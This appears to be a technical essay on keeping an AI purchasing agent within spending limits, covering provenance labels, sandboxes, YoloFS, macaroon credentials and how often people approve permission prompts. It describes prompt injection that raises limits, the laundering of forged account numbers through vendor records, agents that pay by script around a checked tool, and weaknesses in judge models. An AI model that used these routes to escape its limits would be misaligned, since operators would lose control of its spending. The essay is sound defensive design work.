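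The solver can only check requirements that somebody has written. If the draft sets a limit of €5,000 instead of €500 and no requirement mentions €500, the administrator has to notice the mistake. ActGov also assumes that an attacker cannot modify the finished rules, and does not trace each limit to the person who set it. Fei and colleagues propose authorship records for rules, and "Ghost in the Context" describes a policy registry. Both record who set a limit.

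An operator will sometimes want to raise a limit for one purchase. In PACT, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that raises a value's level of trust for a particular role, while the value's original sources stay on record. PACT does not present this as a mechanism for limits, but the finance manager's one-off approval for the printer could work the same way.

### Values that pass through the model

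The runtime can observe what a model read and wrote, but not which of the text it read affected the output. It can assume that all of it did, as FIDES does, or try to work out afterwards which parts did.

Reconstruction can find the wrong source. Suppose the employee mentions a printer that costs €2,000, and a web page contains an instruction to raise the agent's limit to €2,000. A search for the number finds it in the employee's message and gives the limit label 2, although the new limit came from the page. AuthorityFlow reduces this risk by checking what fact the text establishes. The employee's message gives a price, not a limit, so it cannot justify the new value.

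*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, draws a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause a payment without being evidence for anything. A search for supporting evidence can therefore miss the text that influenced the agent.

Untrusted text can also influence a limit without supplying the number. The company's separate limits of €500 for supplies and €20,000 for leases both have label 3. But if the agent asks a quarantined model whether an invoice is for a lease, the invoice's text determines which limit applies. If the runtime counts the model's answer as an input, the rule for combining labels correctly gives the chosen limit label 1. A runtime that tracks only the number would give it label 3. FIDES's formal guarantee likewise covers direct flows of data but not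 the indirect effect of data on which step comes next.

FIDES can accept a yes or no from untrusted text, which makes sense for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request. But when that answer decides between the two limits, it can change the limit by €19,500. A policy should therefore consider what an answer can change as well as how much text it can contain.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee. It describes a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that is tracked through each step of the computation. A computer-checked theorem establishes noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs does not change the probability of any trusted result. The theorem does not cover whether the program finishes. It covers agents that write code, and it applies to the software that calls the model, not just to its design.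 The paper also warns that label tracking is easy to get wrong at a system's boundaries, such as where a value enters from a tool. If the runtime labels a supplier's figure as the operator's when it arrives, the theorem does not protect against this error.

Even perfect tracking does not ensure that the model reasons well. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had labeled the data correctly and hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the model saw only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the descriptions, which were the evidence that mattered.

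### Labels that another model assigns

Several of these systems rely on a language model to decide where a value came from. That model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to steer it if it reads untrusted text.

Fan and colleagues measured the mistakes on 20 real tools. PACT's automatic process assigned the right role to 87.1 per cent of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4 per cent. If the errors were independent, about two-thirds of arguments would have both the right role and the right provenance. PACT defaults to the stricter label when the right one is unclear, so many of the errors only block harmless calls. With correct roles and labels, it made no errors in 17 test scenarios, though the researchers had designed these to show the difference between single arguments and whole calls.

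The results also depend on which model does the checking. AuthorityFlow let 9.0 per cent of attacks through with Qwen3.6-27B, 15.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 24.3 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. The share of clean tasks completed fell in the same order, from 82.6 to 75.7 to 62.5 per cent, so leniency alone does not explain the weaker checkers' results. The agent in these tests was also Qwen3.6-27B, and Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that using a different model as the checker may account for part of the loss.

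AuthGraph has two weaknesses of this kind. First, its planning model has to list the permitted sources for every sensitive parameter, and the checker skips any parameter that the list omits. AuthGraph therefore fails open, whereas PACT blocks the call when a specification is missing. Second, when the text search finds nothing, a model judges the value, and the instructions published by Wang, Li and Tian require that model to accept it unless it can quote an injected instruction from the permitted source. In the flight example, the injected instruction is in the hotel listing, not the flight results, so a judge that followed the published instructions to the letter would accept the false code.

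The value a checking model is supposed to check may also influence its judgment. *Judges Follow the Reference* studies this problem in the verification of tool arguments. In one of its methods, a model first states what a parameter's value should be and where in the context it comes from, without seeing the agent's proposal. ProvenanceGuard takes a similar precaution when it checks for other reasonable actions, hiding the proposed action so that the model doesn't simply find reasons to agree with it.

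*ROPE* (2026) gives the model a much smaller role. People audit a fixed table of the tools that can change something and their sensitive parameters. For each task, a model is called once, reads only trusted input, and determines the task's scope, which software turns into rules. A program outside the agent labels each tool's output with its origin. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code checks the call's parameters against the rules, so an attacker has no model to persuade at that point.

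Limits are the easiest values to label without a model. An email address or a price may legitimately come from many places, but the €500 should come from one setting. The runtime can attach label 3 when it reads that setting and reject any limit that lacks the label.

### Over-labelling

A runtime that labels too much as untrusted blocks useful work. In the FIDES tests, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file caused everything that came after to be labeled as less trusted, so the runtime blocked the agent from scheduling payments. The runtime could not distinguish these tasks from an attack using the labels alone.

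This problem affects limits less than most arguments, because the agent rarely has a good reason to take a limit from outside. The exchange rate is one exception. Another is when the agent proposes a stricter limit than the operator's. Suppose it reads on a web page that a supplier has a history of overcharging, and proposes a limit of €200 for that supplier. The runtime takes the smaller of the operator's €500 and the agent's €200, but under the ordinary rule the result has label 1, because the idea came from a web page. The payment tool would then refuse the €200 limit, even though it is safer than the original.

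The runtime can make an exception here. The smaller of two limits never exceeds either of them, so it can take the higher of their labels:

ℓ(min(L₁, L₂)) = max(ℓ(L₁), ℓ(L₂)).

With L₁ = €500 from the operator, the result has label 3 and cannot exceed €500. The label now means that nobody below the operator could have raised the limit, though others may have lowered it. The exception applies only to upper limits and only when the runtime itself takes the minimum. A number that a model reports as the minimum is still the model's output.

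### A trusted source that is wrong

A label shows where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If the finance manager types €5,000 instead of €500, the limit has label 3 and every check accepts it. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which tracks provenance in tools for designing genome changes, states that its records establish that a number came from a named tool with named inputs, but not that the tool is accurate.

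An attacker can exploit this by changing the trusted source. AuthGraph accepts a flight code that comes from the flight search even if the attacker has altered the flight search. The purchasing agent has the same problem with the company's vendor records. Taking account numbers only from those records, as Trident does, stops a forged email from redirecting a payment. But if the agent is also allowed to update the records, it could copy the forged number into them on Monday and use it to pay the attacker on Friday, when the number would come from a trusted source.

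Costa and colleagues' model covers this case because it also labels the data a tool stores. When the agent copies an account number from an email into the vendor records, the stored number keeps label 1, and Friday's payment fails the check. An ordinary database column or settings file has no place for such a label, so the company has to add one or stop the agent from writing there.

The labels need protection too, because an agent that can change a label from 1 to 3 doesn't need to forge the finance manager's approval. PEN-STACK makes both the result and the provenance record inside it immutable, since a program could still rewrite the source if only the outer object were protected. This prevents ordinary changes within the program, but a later auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the stored records. In their survey, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few systems that report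 any protection against such alteration.

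## Storing limits where the agent cannot write them

Labels protect a limit only while the agent cannot rewrite them, and the same goes for the limit itself. The company can keep its €500 limit in several places. The table goes from the weakest to the strongest:

| Where the limit is | What this stops | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| In an instruction to the model | Large payments by a model that follows the instruction | Prompt injection, compaction and the model's own mistakes |
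| In a settings file that the file tool refuses to edit | Edits through the file tool | Shell commands and other programs in the same user account |
| In a file that the operating system makes read-only to the agent | Edits by every program under that restriction | Programs that run outside it |
| In settings that belong to the administrator | Edits by anything that runs as an ordinary user | A program that pays without reading the settings |
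| On another machine, such as the payment provider's | Edits from the agent's computer, even if an attacker controls it | Anyone who can log in to the provider as the finance manager |

### From an instruction to the payment provider

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports and lost it when its context was compacted in 28, with some overlap. People rarely report an instruction that worked, so these figures don't measure how often instructions fail, but they show that both kinds of failure occur in ordinary use.

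A protected path is stronger because ordinary code enforces it. But in many products that code is part of the file tool, and a shell command can write to the same file without going through it. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of gap in 77 reports. Filtering the text of commands does not reliably prevent this, because many commands have the same effect. Marking the file read-only also helps little if the agent runs in the account that owns the file, because the owner can remove the mark.

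The operating system can keep an agent from changing its stored limits by restricting the agent's process and every program that process starts. This protects the limits only from programs inside the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it. A separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, can sandbox all of Claude Code.

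Even then, the operator has to protect the right files. Claude Code must be able to write to its own configuration folder, but it also loads hooks, permission rules and tool servers from there. Users of the sandbox runtime therefore have to allow writes to the folder and then deny writes to those paths. If they miss one, the agent can leave a rule that takes effect at the next launch, possibly outside the sandbox. On Linux, the runtime also makes its own list of protected files only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a project that the agent downloads later.

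Administrator-owned settings avoid most of these problems. The settings file belongs to another account or comes from a company server, and the agent runs without administrator rights. In Fei and colleagues' tests, approval replies could not change such settings. But the settings constrain only the software that reads them. If the purchasing agent's computer holds the company's bank credential, the model can write a short script that pays directly, without calling the payment tool that checks the administrator's €500 limit.

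The last option is to keep both the limit and the credential off the agent's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy outside its sandbox. The proxy checks each Git request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. The purchasing agent could likewise pay through a service on another server that holds the bank credential and reads the €500 limit from its own settings.

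*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which agents run scientific computations on shared machines. This system also checks limits outside the agent, in the scheduler. An agent's jobs carry the user's own credential, so the scheduler allows the agent no more than it allows the user. For payments, the same arrangement would give the purchasing agent too high a spending limit if the user were the finance manager, so the agent needs its own identity with a lower limit.

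A remote limit fails if the agent can act as the person who sets it. Suppose the finance manager stays logged in to the payment provider's website on the agent's computer, and the agent can operate the browser. The agent can then raise the limit, however well the provider protects its servers.

### YoloFS: rules that only the user can change

Most operating-system restrictions require someone to decide in advance which files the agent will need, which is hard to predict. In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox had either blocked legitimate work or left important files inside it unprotected. Landlock, a common mechanism on Linux, lets a running process add restrictions but never remove them, so the user has to restart the agent to give it access to one more folder.

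Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS so that users can change the rules while the agent works and the agent cannot. It is a file system for Linux that sits on top of the ordinary one, and all the agent's commands reach files through it. Each rule gives a path one of five policies:

- **allow** permits everything.
- **write-ask** permits reading and asks the user before a write.
- **read-only** permits reading and refuses writes.
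- **ask** asks the user about any access.
- **deny** refuses any access.

A path without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest folder above it. When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", the kernel (the core of the operating system) pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. If the user does not answer in time, the kernel denies access. The user can save the answer as a rule, which applies from the next access.

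The agent's programs run with YoloFS as their root file system, so the kernel can tell them from the user's programs. The kernel rejects any attempt by the agent's programs to change a rule or answer a request. YoloFS also holds back every change the agent makes to a file until the user commits it, and the agent cannot commit its own changes.

In one part of the evaluation, agents carried out 112 routine file tasks:

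| System | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of these tasks. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage itself in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes had not been committed, so a user could have rejected them.

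The evaluation gives little evidence of how people would use the system. The projects in the hidden-damage tasks had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and in the routine tasks a program answered "allow" to every request. The results show that YoloFS interrupts the user less often than most alternatives, but they don't show whether users answer its questions well. Neither set of tasks tested whether an agent could change its own rules, so the only evidence for that protection is the system's design. YoloFS controls only files, so it could protect a file that contains the €500 limit but could not stop a payment.

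### Credentials that can only be narrowed

A limit can also be part of the credential that the agent presents when it pays. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, called a macaroon, that contains a list of conditions and a short code that protects the list. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition, but nobody who holds only that macaroon can remove one.

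The code comes from a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right string, and nobody can work back from the string to the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with serial number n:

1. The service computes s₀ = H(K, n).
2. It adds the company's limit and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "amount ≤ 500"). It sends the runtime the serial number, the condition and s₁, and keeps K and s₀ to itself.
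3. For one particular order, the runtime adds the supplier and computes s₂ = H(s₁, "payee = supplier 17"). It gives the agent the serial number, both conditions and s₂.
4. When the agent pays, the service starts again from K, computes the chain from the conditions listed and compares the result with s₂. If the two match, it checks that the payment meets every condition.

Each code is the key for the next step. The agent has s₂, so it can add a third condition, for example before it hands the macaroon to a subagent. To remove the condition on the payee, it would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. If it deletes the condition from the list and still presents s₂, the service calculates a code that does not match. The agent can add "amount ≤ 5,000", but this does not loosen the existing limits because the service requires every condition to hold.

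Adding a condition to a macaroon can therefore only narrow what it allows. The macaroon's structure guarantees this, whereas Progent needs a solver to confirm that a policy update only narrows permissions.

The guarantee holds only if the agent has never held the macaroon with s₁, which it could use to pay any supplier. The runtime therefore has to add the payee condition somewhere the agent cannot read, before handing over the macaroon. A macaroon also works for anyone who steals it, so it should expire soon. The service still has to keep the running total itself.

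Some conditions require proof from another party. For example, the payment service could issue a macaroon for payments up to €2,000 that works only with proof of the finance manager's approval. The condition contains a fresh key, encrypted so that the company's approval service can read it. Once the manager approves, that service uses the key to create a second macaroon and can add its own conditions, such as an expiry after ten minutes. The payment service accepts the payment only if it receives both macaroons. It does not need to identify the manager or connect directly to the approval service.

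In the basic version, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K and anyone with K could also forge macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant that avoids this restriction.

Macaroons are a working technology. The 2014 paper reports measurements of a prototype. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a hosting company describes its own version, which lets customers narrow their own access tokens, but calls macaroons "more talked about than implemented".

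### Agents that change after approval

The finance manager approves an agent as it is set up at the time. Later the agent may get a new model, another tool or a longer memory, and someone may run several copies of it. The stored limit stays the same even though the manager approved a different setup.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a fixed ceiling with room to earn authority beneath it. Let B be the set of actions that the operator permits at most, and Q the set that the runtime currently proposes to allow. The agent gets

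P = Q ∩ B.

P can shrink at any time. It can grow if the agent meets conditions that the operator set in advance, but only the operator can replace B. Suppose P lets the purchasing agent pay up to €100 at first, and the agent can earn a higher limit through correct orders, up to the €500 ceiling set by B. If the agent falsifies its record of correct orders, it gets the €500 limit too early, but the manager had already accepted that amount.

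If the agent can influence its record, a good record can therefore reduce the expected loss but not the worst case. To guarantee that the loss stays below €500, the company needs evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an outside test or a new signature from the manager.

The operator also lists in advance which changes leave the approval in force. If any other change occurs, the runtime suspends the approval before the next action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Changes outside the agent can also trigger a suspension. For example, an agent that moves from comparing quotes to signing contracts may have the same model and tools, but its mistakes now cost more.

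Zhang and Zhang prove that no action exceeds the ceiling if four assumptions hold: the monitor checks every action that matters, it never underestimates what an action will do, subagents get no more than the ceiling allows, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. This is a formal proposal, and they have not measured how often it would interrupt harmless work.

Another design detects changes automatically. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties the agent's credential to a hash of its tools, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The agent gets access only if

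hash(tools now) = hash(tools at certification).

The fingerprint covers each tool's version, code and permissions. If the purchasing agent acquires a web browser, the fingerprint no longer matches and the agent loses access until a person certifies it again. The check takes about 97 microseconds in the prototype. In tests, the prototype detected seven prepared attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms.

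The fingerprint deliberately leaves out memory, so an agent with a false permission in its notes keeps its credential. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description, and the provider can change what the tool does without changing the description. Hashing the agent's entire state would catch more changes, but Zhang and Zhang point out that it would also reject many harmless ones. For example, a purchasing agent that saves a note after each order would need a new certificate every time.

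Copies create a different problem. In Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two modified copies. If each copy inherits the original's permission, the pair can spend 200, although neither breaks its own limit. Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents that divides what is left. If the original budget is B, the agents have spent S and the active copies hold budgets b₁ to bₖ, the ledger ensures that

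S + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

If the purchasing agent has spent €700 of its €1,000 for the day, two copies could split the remaining €300, with €200 for one and €100 for the other. The ledger withdraws the original's authority in the same step that activates the copies, so a crash cannot leave all three able to pay. If the company restores an earlier version of the agent, the €700 remains spent. If it revokes a version, it also revokes everything descended from that version, including copies that are offline.

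Both implementations of Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, and the prototype kept its records consistent through 16 simulated crashes. The prototype does not verify signatures or check who is calling it, so a company would have to add both checks. The proofs also assume that every payment goes through the ledger.

The purchasing agent may not need a ledger of generations. If the payment service applies one budget to the whole company, regardless of which copy makes the request, all the copies draw on the same €300. The ledger becomes useful when copies need separate budgets, or when different services check them. The case of different services is still poorly covered. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main gaps, limits on combined actions and enforcement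 at the moment of the call.

### Asking for a higher limit

A limit that the agent cannot write makes more work for the operator. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If changing a limit takes too much effort, people switch it off. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user disabled Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

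The agent therefore needs a way to propose a change without being able to make it. The rewritten payment tool already does this for single payments, by sending the finance manager the agent's request and its reason. The same channel can handle changes to the limit if the company adds some safeguards:

- The payment service refuses outright anything above a fixed ceiling, such as €5,000.
- The finance manager confirms on a device that the agent cannot operate. If no answer arrives, the old value stays.
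- The service makes the change itself and sets an expiry date.

Some systems already do part of this. YoloFS accepts answers only from the user and refuses if none arrives in time. PegasusAI Studio asks the user before an agent writes to its own configuration, because the write could change the agent's permissions.

The channel depends on the manager reading each request, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful user would also approve most of them. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early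 in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make its classifier the default. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Surveys support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because they use agents more. Warnings alone may therefore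 not help much.

Experience seems to make reviewers more lenient too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

Requests to raise a limit may get more attention than routine prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain privileges. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Plans are rarer and easier to understand than commands, but they may also be wrong more often, and the figures don't show which of these explains the difference in rejection rates.

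If the finance manager did no better than Anthropic's testers, about one bad request in seven would fail. A second, independent approver would raise this only to about one in four, since

1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25.

The fixed ceiling is important because it limits the damage from a careless approval. The channel should produce few requests. If the manager approves the same kind of exception every week, the company should change the standing limit after a proper review. A classifier can reject obviously bad proposals before the manager sees them, but it should not be able to approve any.

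### An audit of the purchasing agent

An operator can check a design by listing every value that affects what the agent may do, which people and programs can write each value, and what happens if it is missing. Some software treats a missing limit as no limit. Anthropic's sandbox runtime avoids this. If its settings file is invalid, it does not start. If the default file does not exist, it starts with no network access and very few writable folders. Starting with these restrictions is safe, but the operator may not notice that the intended settings never loaded.

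The audit below assumes that the company has moved payments to a separate service, as described above, and given the agent no login to it beyond a narrow credential:

| Value | Who can write it | Which checks read it | When it is reloaded | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment, €500 | Finance manager | Payment service | At each payment | The service refuses all payments |
| Daily budget, €1,000 | Finance manager | Payment service, when it reserves money | At each payment | The service refuses all payments |
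| Amount spent today | Payment service, from its own records | The check on the daily budget | In the same step as each reservation | The service stops until it has rebuilt the total |
| Suppliers' account numbers | Finance department; the agent can only propose changes | Payment service, when it looks up the payee | At each payment | The service refuses to pay that supplier |
| Class of purchase, supplies or lease | Finance department, in the supplier's record | The step that selects the limit | At each payment | The lower limit applies |
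| One-off approval | Payment service, after the manager confirms | The check on payments above €500 | At each payment; it ends after one use | The €500 limit applies |
| Ceiling on one-off approvals, €5,000 | Two directors together | The approval channel | At each request | The channel grants no exceptions |
| The agent's payment credential | Payment service; the runtime can add conditions | Payment service | At each payment; it expires daily | The service refuses the payment |
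| List of permitted tools | Administrator | Runtime and sandbox | At start-up | The runtime does not start |
| Copy of the limits in the model's context | Runtime | None; it helps the model plan | Before each call to the model | The agent may propose payments that the service refuses |
| The agent's memory | The agent | None | At the start of each session | The agent asks again about preferences |
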